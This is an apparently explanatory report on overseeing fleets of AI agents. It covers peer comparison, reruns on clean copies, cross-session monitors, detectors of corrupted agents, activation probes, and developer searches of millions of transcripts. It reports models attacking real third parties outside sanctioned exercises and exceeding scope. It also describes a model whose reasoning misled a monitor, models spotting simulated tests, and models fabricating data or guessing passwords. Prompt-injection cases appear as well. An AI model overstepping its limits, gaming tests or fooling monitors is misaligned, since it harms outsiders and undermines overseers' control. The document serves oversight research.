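Under these conditions, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. It took 17 of the 19 actions that UK AISI catalogued. If the runs were independent, the true rate in this exercise would probably lie between 11% and 35%. Some agents reused what others had left, so the runs were not quite independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

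Suppose five of the company's 100,000 daily sessions were exercises of this kind. At a rate of 21%, about one session a day would deviate, the same base rate as in the hijacking. But ending that session would do little good, because the next day's exercises would produce another. The company would have to close off the internet, change the exercise or use a different model. Sampling by type of task would be much more likely to catch the problem than random sampling, since a random sample of 1,000 sessions would include at least one of the five exercises only about 5% of the time.

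Anthropic's incidents show a similar contrast. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the four cases it already knew about. But when it built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how widely the behaviour occurs by simulating 100 different hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the agent then attacked someone outside the exercise, such as a maintainer of public software. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less. Some of the low rates are hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models wrote much more often than Mythos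 5 that they might be in an alignment test.

All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises. UK AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, so the 21% can't be applied to agents that answer suppliers' queries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. Anthropic considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but warns that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

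### Where copies are poor witnesses

Office software and robot swarms both compare a member with its peers. The argument for doing so runs:

1. Most members of the fleet are sound.
2. Sound members make mistakes independently of one another.
3. A deviating member behaves differently from sound ones.
4. So a member that differs from the majority is probably deviating.

Even different models are unlikely to make errors independently, as the tests of language-model judges showed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models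 and among those that share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Copies of one model have even more in common than the models in these studies.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a shared error of this sort when they asked several models whether the software maintainer in UK AISI's incident was a real person. One common argument was that the maintainer was probably an AI persona because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too. Every model gave some justifications that the researchers judged clearly invalid. All of these supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, so a vote among the models would not cancel out the errors.

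If the fault is in the weights, the fleet may also lack a sound majority. How much this matters depends on how often the fault makes an agent deviate. Suppose an overseer compares five independent runs of one task. If each has a 21% chance of deviating, a majority will deviate only about 7% of the time, and the comparison will usually identify the deviating runs. If each has a 60% chance, a majority will deviate 68% of the time, and the overseer will usually suspect the agents that behaved properly.

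When every copy reacts the same way, comparing the copies with one another won't reveal a problem. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same exercise all attacked the same real company, so none of them would have stood out. Similarly, comparing Waymo's cars with one another would not reveal a fault in the software they share.

### Where copies are a good baseline

Shared weights may, though, make an agent hijacked by injected text easier to spot than a dishonest employee. Honest sales staff in the earlier example varied so much that a thief who copied 50 contracts a week was only 1.3 standard deviations above the average of 30. Some of that variation came from personal habits, which copies of one model don't have. If AI agents doing the same job had a standard deviation of 3, an agent that copied 50 contracts would be 6.7 standard deviations above average.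 The figure of 3 is invented, and agents with different customers or prompts would vary more.

The overseer can also do something that is impossible with an employee, which is to run the same task again on a clean copy. For the session that opened the poisoned document, the company would:

1. Start new sessions with the same model, prompt and task, but without the document or any memory saved since it arrived.
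2. Replace the real tools with simulated ones, so that no more customer records can leave.
3. Repeat the task several times, because a single run may differ from the original by chance.
4. Put the document back and repeat the task again.

| Without the document | With the document | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No records sent | Records sent | The document hijacks the agent |
| Records sent | Records sent | The model, its prompt or a tool is at fault |
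| No records sent | No records sent | A rare event, or a cause that the rerun left out |

The company could do this only for sessions that raise an alarm. Rerunning each of the 100 sessions flagged daily 20 times would add 2,000 sessions, or 2% of its traffic. A handful of reruns would not be enough, because at Mythos 5's rate of 21%, three independent reruns would all look sound about half of the time, while 20 would all look sound only about 1% of the time.

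One of the models Anthropic reran was an internal research model that had broken into other organisations' systems, then stopped once it concluded they were real. In most reruns it kept attacking, so the original transcript probably made it look more careful than it was. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Reruns can also test a remedy before anyone relies on it. After 16 clarifications failed to stop Mythos 5 from attacking, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in three of 25 reruns. Developers would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where it might work better than in a summary. But after seeing this result, a company would be unwise to assume that a new instruction fully fixes the problem.

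The simulated tools are a weakness of the method. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs of the 100 challenges, and the researchers left the model out of their replays of the incident because it so often recognised the simulation. A clean copy that behaves well in a rerun may be doing so because it has recognised the test.

A clean copy can also review the suspect's actions instead of repeating the task. This is more promising than the copies' shared errors suggest, because a model may condemn an act it would carry out itself. In the replays, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. But the suspect's explanations may mislead the reviewer. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor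 that the environment was simulated. The overseer could first show the reviewer only what the agent did and what its tools returned.

### Joining evidence across sessions

Reruns start from a session that already looks suspicious. Sometimes no single session does, because an attacker has divided a harmful project among several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite a hacking campaign against 30 victims that Anthropic identified by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. They built a monitor that does this while the sessions are running:

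1. A language model gives each new request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and uses it to find the closest cluster of earlier conversations. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
3. Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, without duplicates and in order of score.
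4. If the new request scores highly, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set threshold, a second check begins. A language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related conversations and allows or refuses it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for a single request and 2.5 for a cluster. Six sessions that each score 0.5 would pass separately, but together they score 3.0 and trigger the second check. The system compares each request with a summary of each cluster instead of every earlier conversation, so it adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

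To test their monitor, Brown and colleagues hid 50 simulated attacks, based on cybersecurity exercises, among harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants. They used 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. They compared it with a standard monitor that used the same language model but judged each conversation alone.

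| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

At a more sensitive setting, the stateful monitor detected 85% of attacks amid the heavier traffic and refused 4.3% of innocent conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9% of innocent conversations to detect as many attacks. The stateful monitor also acted sooner, with a 99th percentile of 25.4 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that detected 68.3% of attacks.

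In each row, the detection rate is a share of attacks, while the false positive rate is a share of conversations. An attack counted as detected if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so detecting 65.8% of attacks doesn't mean stopping 65.8% of harmful conversations. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse about 1,470 of the company's innocent sessions every day, which is too many for a system that interrupts people's work. Harmful conversations also made up about 1% of the heavier traffic, far above one in 100,000, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows.

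Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full access to its workings. They found that ambiguous conversations stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious examples. Innocent work can also easily build up a cluster, for instance when a whole team is repairing the same login system. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, which it was not designed to detect, because people reused similar prompts under different accounts.

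This method does little to detect a lone hijacked session, just as BotMiner could not detect a lone bot. But a poisoned document that reaches 20 sessions may well leave 20 similar traces, and the company could join them to identify the document as the common cause.

### Identifiers, logs and privacy

Similarity of content is a rather indirect way to connect sessions, and an overseer would do better with a record of which agent did what. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to provide that record. The identifiers would show whether an AI agent was involved in an interaction and which one, including when it used outside tools. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as one chat session. It compares this to identifying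 a particular Boeing 747 with an ID that also leads to information about other aircraft of the same type. An overseer of copies needs information about both the instance and its type, because one agent's record may reveal a fault in every agent that shares its weights.

Subagents need their own IDs, with a link to the agent that created them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an ordinary access token can't provide this link or connect an agent's dealings with different organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends IDs that distinguish otherwise identical agents, together with logs of each action, handover and intermediate result. In the company's case, investigators could use such a log to trace the outgoing records to the subagent, then to the document it had opened, and then to every other session that opened that document. The same paper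 also advises companies to decide in advance who is accountable for a failure, since investigators may never find a single agent that caused it.

An ID is only as reliable as the system that issues and protects it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal IDs, or use them to target particular agents and their users. Actions taken under a stolen ID would lead the overseer to the wrong agent.

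The main objection to linking records is privacy. Suppose an employee asks the company's agents about a medical condition on Monday, parental leave on Wednesday and a rival's job advertisement on Friday. Linked together, these sessions reveal far more than the employee chose to tell anyone. Chan and colleagues also discuss the risk that such records concentrate power among those who hold them. Brown and colleagues' monitor works without names, but it compares conversations from different users, including innocent users whose work resembles an attack.

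Connected cars face the same conflict. They use changing pseudonyms that a central authority can link, and a similar arrangement could suit AI agents. The company could leave the model and deployment visible in every log, but seal the link to the user until an alarm justifies opening it. It would also have to choose how long to keep those links. Deleting them after a week would protect its staff better, but would make it much harder to connect the steps of a theft that took a month.

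## Experiments on finding a corrupted agent in a team of language-model agents

An overseer who can trace every action to an agent still has to work out which agent is corrupted. Researchers have tested automatic ways to identify it mostly on small teams of language-model agents that discuss a task and can mislead one another.

Suppose eight agents have to agree on the date of Groundhog Day. Seven answer 2 February, but researchers have filled the eighth agent's memory with passages giving the date as 15 March and prompted it to convince the others. The agents read one another's answers and reply again, typically for three rounds. A detector has to identify the corrupted agent, preferably before other agents adopt its answer. The question and the false passages come from tests in *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

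Most of these experiments use three kinds of attack:

- malicious instructions in an agent's prompt
- false records in its memory
- a tool that returns hidden instructions, such as a search for a budget note that returns a request to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock

The experiments also vary the team's layout, meaning which agents can message which. In a chain, each agent writes only to the next one, while in a star they all communicate through a central agent.

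### Learning from labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a detector on conversations in which they had labelled the attackers. It works as follows:

1. After each round, the system turns each agent's messages into an embedding, and does the same for the messages between each pair of agents.
2. A graph neural network, which treats the agents as points and their messages as links, adjusts each agent's embedding to reflect what its neighbours sent it.
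3. A classifier turns the result into a probability that the agent is corrupted.
4. If the probability is high, the system stops passing on that agent's messages.

In a star-shaped team of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions, the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers rose from 25% to 74% in three rounds without the detector, but only to 29% with it. When the researchers attacked the tools of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, however, the share was higher with the detector than without it in all four team layouts (24–29% against 17–26%). These figures measure damage rather than how well the detector finds corrupted agents, and some agents would have answered wrongly even without an attack.

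The detector transferred fairly well to other models and larger teams. Wang and colleagues trained it on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, but its accuracy at recognising memory attacks was still mostly above 75% on four other models. A version trained on teams of eight also worked on teams of 20 to 80. With 65 agents, it cut the share of wrong or malicious answers after three rounds from 51% to 12%. However, accuracy doesn't distinguish missed attackers from falsely accused agents, and false accusations matter far more when attackers are rare.

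### Learning from sound teams

Labelled attacks are hard to collect, and the next attack may look different. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained a detector only on conversations without attackers:

1. The system combines the embedding of each agent's answer with the average for its neighbours and the average for the whole team.
2. During training, it adds random noise to some agents' embeddings to imitate corruption.
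3. A neural network learns to produce similar outputs for sound agents and different ones for the noisy agents.
4. In use, the system compares each agent's output with those of all *N* agents in the team:

score of agent *i* = −(1/*N*) × the sum of its similarities to every agent, itself included

Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between agents of the same kind and 0.2 between a sound agent and a corrupted one. In a team of five with one corrupted agent, that agent has the highest score, −0.36, against −0.78 for the others, so the detector flags it. If three agents are corrupted in the same way, they score −0.64 and the two sound agents score −0.50, so the detector flags the sound ones. The detector therefore depends on a sound majority, as do the robots that judge their neighbours.

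A single embedding of a long answer can also hide a short malicious passage. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, address this with XG-Guard, which examines individual tokens as well as whole answers. It averages the team's embeddings to represent the theme of the conversation, then measures how far each agent is from that theme:

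score = whole-answer distance + *c* × token distance

Both distances are on a common scale, and *c* is their covariance. If agents with a high value on one distance tend to have a low value on the other, *c* is negative and reverses the effect of the token distance. XG-Guard can also highlight the words that raised an agent's score, such as "find the personal details", though it sometimes highlights punctuation.

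Pan and colleagues compared the three detectors on six datasets and four layouts, mainly with GPT-4o-mini agents. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted agent ranks above a randomly chosen uncorrupted one.

| Detector | Training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Labelled attacks | 95–100% |
| XG-Guard | Sound teams only | 87–99.6% |
| BlindGuard | Sound teams only | 56–94% |

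XG-Guard did worst against malicious prompts on common-sense questions. It did almost as well as G-Safeguard on tool attacks. This suggests that a detector can find some attacks without having seen examples of them.

In these tests, Pan and colleagues flagged the three highest-scoring agents in every team, whatever their scores. A team with no corrupted agent would still produce three false alarms. If a company divided 10,000 agents into 1,250 teams of eight and one agent was corrupted, this rule would flag 3,750 agents, a precision of at most 0.03%. A score threshold would avoid this, but Pan and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for one.

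### Measuring internal activations

All of these detectors examine only what the agents write, so they may miss a corrupted agent whose answers look ordinary. Xu and colleagues' detector, AcMAS, instead uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

1. The system runs agents on harmless tasks and records the activations in the model's last layer as it produces the final token of each response.
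2. It scales each set of activations to length 1 and averages them into a prototype of normal behaviour.
3. For each new response, it calculates a deviation score, which is 1 minus the dot product of the scaled activations and the prototype.
4. It flags the agent if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.12.

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on four open-weight models, in teams of 8 to 80 agents with up to 40% corrupted. They wrote the malicious prompts to resemble ordinary ones. They also retested the two older detectors in teams that worked in rounds and in teams whose agents acted whenever a task reached them, as agents in real software often do. The ranges below are for GPT-OSS-20B across five datasets.

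| Detector | Detection rate, rounds | False positive rate, rounds | Detection rate, no rounds | False positive rate, no rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |

Without rounds, G-Safeguard did little better than chance, and BlindGuard flagged a larger share of the uncorrupted agents than of the corrupted ones. Xu and colleagues designed both the best-performing detector and the test, so an independent comparison might show a smaller gap. They also used labelled attacks to set the alarm threshold, although the best value varied only between 0.10 and 0.14 across attacks.

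The method requires access to a model's activations. A company can get this access for an open-weight model it runs itself, but for a closed model it has to rely on the developer. Some developers use activations in their own monitoring.

The same experiments show that isolating suspected agents can keep a team from finishing its tasks. In one test, five agents each did a different part of a question-answering task. When G-Safeguard isolated the agents it suspected, the team finished 68% of its tasks, down from 96%. AcMAS instead moved a suspected agent's activations towards the prototype and had that agent answer again, and the team finished 96% of its tasks.

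### Learning the usual order of tool calls

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, looked at what an agent does instead of what it writes. Their detector needs only a log of the agent's tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order. Take an agent that directs patients to hospital departments:

1. From normal runs, the system learns which tools come before others and which can come in any order. The agent always looks up symptoms before it contacts a department, but it may contact orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.
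2. It splits each run into short sequences, such as a symptom lookup followed by a referral to orthopaedics.
3. A language model summarises when each sequence is appropriate. Knee pain and arm pain, for example, both justify a referral to orthopaedics.
4. The system flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one in the wrong circumstances, such as a referral to the ear, nose and throat department for foot pain.

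The method gives a yes-or-no verdict. Liu and colleagues tested it on the hospital agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests, so each test involved a single agent rather than a team. For each agent, they created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, and half had familiar sequences with the wrong content.

With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, the detector caught 289 of the hospital agent's 300 abnormal runs, while DeepSeek-V3 alone caught 233. The published precision and accuracy are consistent with a test that included 300 normal runs, of which the detector wrongly flagged about ten (3%). For the purchasing agent, it caught 280 abnormal runs and wrongly flagged about 21 normal ones (7%). With the smaller Gemma 3 in place of DeepSeek-V3, the false positive rate on the hospital runs rose from about 3% to about 36%.

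In a separate exercise at a technology company, the detector caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences planted by a red team. In one case, a hidden payload in a public repository made a vulnerability-hunting agent write its report before checking its findings. The payload also replaced a link to legitimate code with a script, and when the agent ran the script, it opened an outside connection.

The method suits agents that repeat a fixed procedure. An agent that writes software or does research will often have good reasons to use its tools in a new order, and each new order would set off a false alarm. The detector also never discards an ordering it has learned, so a corrupted run among the training examples could permanently make that run's behaviour look normal.

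### One corrupted agent in 10,000

AcMAS has the most complete published error rates among these detectors. The next table applies Bayes's rule to 10,000 agents using AcMAS's best results, a 95% detection rate and a 4% false positive rate.

| Share of corrupted agents | Corrupted agents flagged | Sound agents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,800 | 240 | 94% |
| 1 in 8 | 1,188 | 350 | 77% |
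| 1 in 100 | 95 | 396 | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | 400 | 0.24% |

The likelihood ratio is about 24, so with one corrupted agent in 10,000, only about one alarm in 420 would be correct. AlignmentCheck, which judges single agents from their transcripts, has a similar ratio. Access to activations therefore doesn't solve the base-rate problem, at least at this level of accuracy.

Xu and colleagues report a precision of up to 96%. At these error rates, that precision would mean roughly half of the responses they tested came from corrupted agents. This is more than the 40% they describe, possibly because they also counted some agents that an attacker had misled.

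If one agent in 10,000 is corrupted, the false positive rate would have to fall from 4% to just under 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct. To demonstrate that rate, the detector would have to process more than 30,000 sound responses without a false alarm. Watching each agent for longer could help. If the detector's errors were independent between rounds, an agent flagged three times in a row would have a 57% chance of being corrupted. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a sound agent with an unusual job will probably look unusual in every round.

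### Unfamiliar work and unplanned misalignment

Even a false positive rate of 4% assumes that the agents are doing familiar work. When Xu and colleagues built the prototype from common-sense questions and then gave the agents tasks with tools, AcMAS flagged every sound agent. They then added normal runs of the new task to the 100 original ones:

| Normal runs of the new task added | False positive rate |
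|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 150 | 70% |
| 200 | 16% |
| 300 | 7% |

Discarding the old prototype is quicker, since a new one takes only 50 to 100 runs. That is manageable for one task, but a company with 40 deployments might need 40 prototypes, and an agent that changes task halfway through a session would need more than one.

In all of these experiments, the researchers corrupted the agents themselves. They need to know which agents are corrupted to calculate a detection rate. Most of the corrupted agents argue for a false answer or follow an outsider's instructions. The agent in UK AISI's exercise, however, was still trying to finish its assigned task when it invented people to get its code accepted. Every copy of the model had the same weights, and a prototype made from the model's ordinary runs would include whatever habits its training gave it. Nobody has shown whether the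 agent's activations during the attack would have looked unusual.

### Tracking change through repeated questions

An overseer can also look for change without examples of attacks or access to activations. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this by asking every agent the same questions on different dates:

1. Each agent answers each question several times, and the system averages the embeddings of its answers.
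2. The system measures the distance between every pair of agents on every pair of dates.
3. It places each agent at each date on a map with a few dimensions, keeping those distances as accurate as it can.
4. To test one agent, it measures how far that agent moved between two dates. It then shuffles the agent's answers between the dates many times and counts how often the shuffled answers produce a move at least as large.

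If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the observed one, the overseer can conclude that the agent's answers to those questions have changed. The test doesn't show whether the change is harmful or what caused it, which could be a new model, a new database or a change in the world. A model that has been misaligned since its training may show no change.

Bridgeford and Helm tested 99 simulated members of the US Congress. All ran on the same small model, but each could look up a different politician's tweets. They answered 100 questions on public health, 100 on politics and 100 on sweets, at 14 dates between 2018 and 2024. Their answers changed on all three subjects. On public health, the largest changes clustered around the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (p = 0.014). The correlation was weaker for politics (0.34, p = 0.11) and almost zero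 for sweets. The questions about sweets were a control, and an overseer could use similar questions to distinguish a general drift in style from a change on a subject that matters.

In simulations with a 5% significance level, the test wrongly flagged 5% to 10% of unchanged agents, which would mean 500 to 1,000 false alarms among 10,000 agents. A version that splits the data keeps the rate at about 5% but misses slightly more real changes. A stricter threshold would take much more computation. Bonferroni's correction for 10,000 agents requires a p-value of 0.000005, which a shuffling test can reach only with about 200,000 shuffles per agent. The system has to redraw the map after each shuffle. The method also suits agents that persist for months better than sessions that last a few minutes, because a hijacked session might answer all 100 questions normally while it sends out customer records.

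Bridgeford and Helm's group test needs much less computation because it reuses the same map. It checks whether a whole group has moved, so a single deviating agent in a large group would probably have little effect on the result.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, used these maps to monitor a team continuously. They reduced the whole team to one number at each step and, following Shewhart's rule, raised an alarm when that number was too many standard deviations from its past average. In their main experiment, five GPT-4o-mini agents learned from one another, and one eventually began giving a fixed phrase instead of real answers.

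The chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned when its baseline was fixed at the start. A baseline taken from the last 200 steps avoided most of these, and the chart still raised several alarms when the agent changed abruptly. But a moving baseline can absorb a gradual change, as it did with the salesperson's growing thefts.

The chart shows that something in the team has changed, but it doesn't identify the agent responsible. Helm and colleagues also simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents, with a simple rule in place of the language model. In the larger networks, they tracked a panel of 100 agents chosen to include a deviating one. An overseer can't choose a panel that way, and if 100 of 100,000 agents were deviating, a random panel of 100 would include at least one only about 10% of the time.

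## How AI developers search millions of agent runs

AI developers search agent transcripts in stages because testing, training and everyday use by staff produce hundreds of millions of them. A quick check covers every transcript, and slower reviewers read only those it flags.

### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic reported a search of this kind in September 2026. It already knew of four incidents in which Claude models had got into real outside systems during hacking exercises, and it wanted to know whether there were more. Anthropic took three steps:

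1. It collected about 481 million transcripts, including hacking exercises, other evaluations, training runs and the logs of subagents.
2. It scanned them all for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses.
3. It had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan passed on, or 1.9% of the total.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

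The scan mainly made the review affordable. At the earlier price of $15 per 100 transcripts, having a model read 9.2 million transcripts would cost about $1.4 million, compared with $72 million for all 481 million. The model still needed a very low false positive rate, because wrongly flagging one transcript in 1,000 would have left people with about 9,200 false alarms to check.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. That rate doesn't measure the chance that an agent with internet access will attack a stranger, because many of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do so. Anthropic had earlier searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That is one in 47,000, about 2,500 times the rate in the larger search.

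Milder misbehaviour is much more common. The next table combines Anthropic's own figures with those in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

| Behaviour | Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mild rationalising, such as finding a loophole in an instruction | Training episode, five models late in training | 2.0–2.7% |
| Reckless, dishonest or destructive acts excused because the setting was simulated | Training episode, Mythos 5 | 0.025% |
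| Getting round a restriction | Response, Mythos Preview | under 0.01% |
| Unauthorised data transfer | Response, Mythos Preview | under 0.0002% |
| Breaking into an outside system | Transcript, many models | 7 in 481 million (four incidents, one of which involved four runs) |

The rows are only roughly comparable because their units differ. Each row shows the share of cases that a search flagged, which may be well above or below the true rate. In Anthropic's investigation, language models did most of the grading, and the researchers could not check every verdict by hand. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of cases with no misbehaviour, about half of a 2% flagged rate would be false positives.

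The cases in the second row were concentrated in certain tasks that involved operating a computer or website. Some of those tasks were faulty and could not be solved, so the model tried guessing passwords or making up data. A search can therefore reveal a bad task as well as a bad agent. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of the faulty tasks.

### What the earlier search missed

The fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system, was not among the 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic had wanted to publish quickly and relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant records. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was about to start an independent investigation.

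No detector had misjudged the January run, because none had read it. If deviating runs are equally common in the transcripts that a developer searches and those it doesn't, then:

share of deviating runs found = share of transcripts searched × detection rate

A detector that catches 95% of what it reads finds only 76% of deviating runs if it reads 80% of the transcripts.

Finding all four incidents again is rather weak evidence of a high detection rate, since a search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The lack of new incidents is more informative. If there had been five others of the same kind, even a search with that 47% rate would have missed all five only about 4% of the time. There could easily be one more, but it is unlikely that many similar break-ins went undetected.

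"Similar" is an important limit here because all four incidents happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. The first scan also looked only for signs of internet access, so if an agent had deleted its user's files without going online, Claude might never have received the transcript.

A better test would plant invented attacks among the transcripts and track them through every stage, because a later filter can discard a run that an earlier one flagged. If the scan keeps 95% of the planted attacks, the reviewer keeps 80% of those, and a final check keeps 90% of what remains, the whole search finds about 68%. Publishing only the scan's 95% would make the search look much better than it is.

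### How OpenAI's monitoring changed

Anthropic carried out its search after the damage. OpenAI has built a system that monitors its agents continuously, and it changed considerably during 2026.

In March, OpenAI relied mainly on one powerful model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review the coding agents its staff used. The model read each run in full, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the most serious cases reached a person within 30 minutes. The model flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but this is a weak test because employees may notice only the obvious cases.

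OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor that follows a run as it happens. If the agent seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. This improves on reviewing finished runs because it can prevent some of the harm.

By October, OpenAI had arranged its monitoring in layers:

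1. Activation probes check the model's internal activity.
2. A reviewer model reads runs that the probes flag, along with a random sample of those they don't.
3. An investigative agent examines suspicious runs more closely.
4. A further automated investigation follows.
5. People decide how to respond.

The probes make it possible to check everything. If a second model of similar size read every run, it could roughly double the cost of running the agents. A probe uses the activations that the agent's model has already computed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

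score = *w*₁ × *a*₁ + *w*₂ × *a*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *a*s are activations, the *w*s are their weights and *b* is a constant. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token. A probe that reads 10,000 activations adds about 20,000, or one ten-millionth as many.

Linear probes are surprisingly accurate for how little compute they use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored. Retraining only the model's final layer worked better, outperforming separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. Probes also worked well as a first stage of detection.

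Probes can probably learn to detect jailbreaks more easily than misaligned behaviour, because developers can collect many examples of jailbreaks. A probe that checks every token also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it raises one per million tokens and its errors are independent, it would flag about 5% of harmless 50,000-token runs. Errors on neighbouring tokens are likely to coincide, which would lower that share, but the developer still has to set the threshold using the false alarm rate for whole runs.

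An investigator can question a copy of the agent paused partway through its run, which a reviewer that only reads the transcript cannot do. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, the model answered in 75% of samples that it had authority to attack the real company. When the researchers then asked who had granted that authority and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model answered every time that the authority did not extend that far.

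Such answers depend heavily on how the investigator asks. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13% of the time in response to ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when Anthropic's researchers described its answer as a private note. The researchers also examined the model's activations with tools that translate them into words. Because those tools can produce false explanations, the researchers treated the results as meaningful only when two tools pointed to similar concepts.

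### Estimating the misses

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways to measure alignment, along with fixed tests and adversarial auditing. But developers can't tell how often a model misbehaves from the number of flagged runs unless they also know how many cases the monitor misses. Checking a random sample of unflagged runs helps them estimate this.

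Suppose a developer has a million runs a day. The probes flag 10,000, and reviewers confirm that 900 of those are deviating, so the precision is 9%. Precision doesn't measure how many deviating runs the probes missed, so the reviewers also read a random 10,000 of the 990,000 unflagged runs and find one that is deviating. Since they read one in 99 of the unflagged runs, the best estimate is that the probes missed 99 deviating runs, which gives a detection rate of 90%.

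Because the estimate rests on a single case, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about three missed runs to about 550. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere between 62% and nearly 100%. A week of sampling would narrow the interval considerably.

The method hardly works for very rare behaviour. If one run in 100,000 is hijacked and the probes catch 90% of these, they miss about one a day. A random sample of 10,000 of that day's unflagged runs has only a 1% chance of including the missed run. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one missed hijacking, reviewers would have to read about three million unflagged runs.

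The developer can improve the odds of finding missed runs by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely, such as among runs that scored just below the threshold. It then has to weight each sampled run by the inverse of its chance of selection. A missed run counts as ten if reviewers read one in ten runs from its group, and as 1,000 if they read one in 1,000.

These estimates all depend on the reviewer recognising a deviating run when it reads one. If the reviewer and the probes miss the same kinds of deviation, the sample will make the probes look better than they are. Having people, or at least a model from a different family, read part of the sample would provide some check on this.

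### Tests on recorded incidents

Developers can also replay known incidents to a monitor. Anthropic did this with the three incidents it had investigated in depth, using monitors designed for different purposes:

- The cyber classifiers stop users from hacking with Claude, and end a session if they flag a single turn.
- Auto mode, a feature of the coding tool Claude Code, checks proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous.
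- The offline monitor reviews runs afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless acts.

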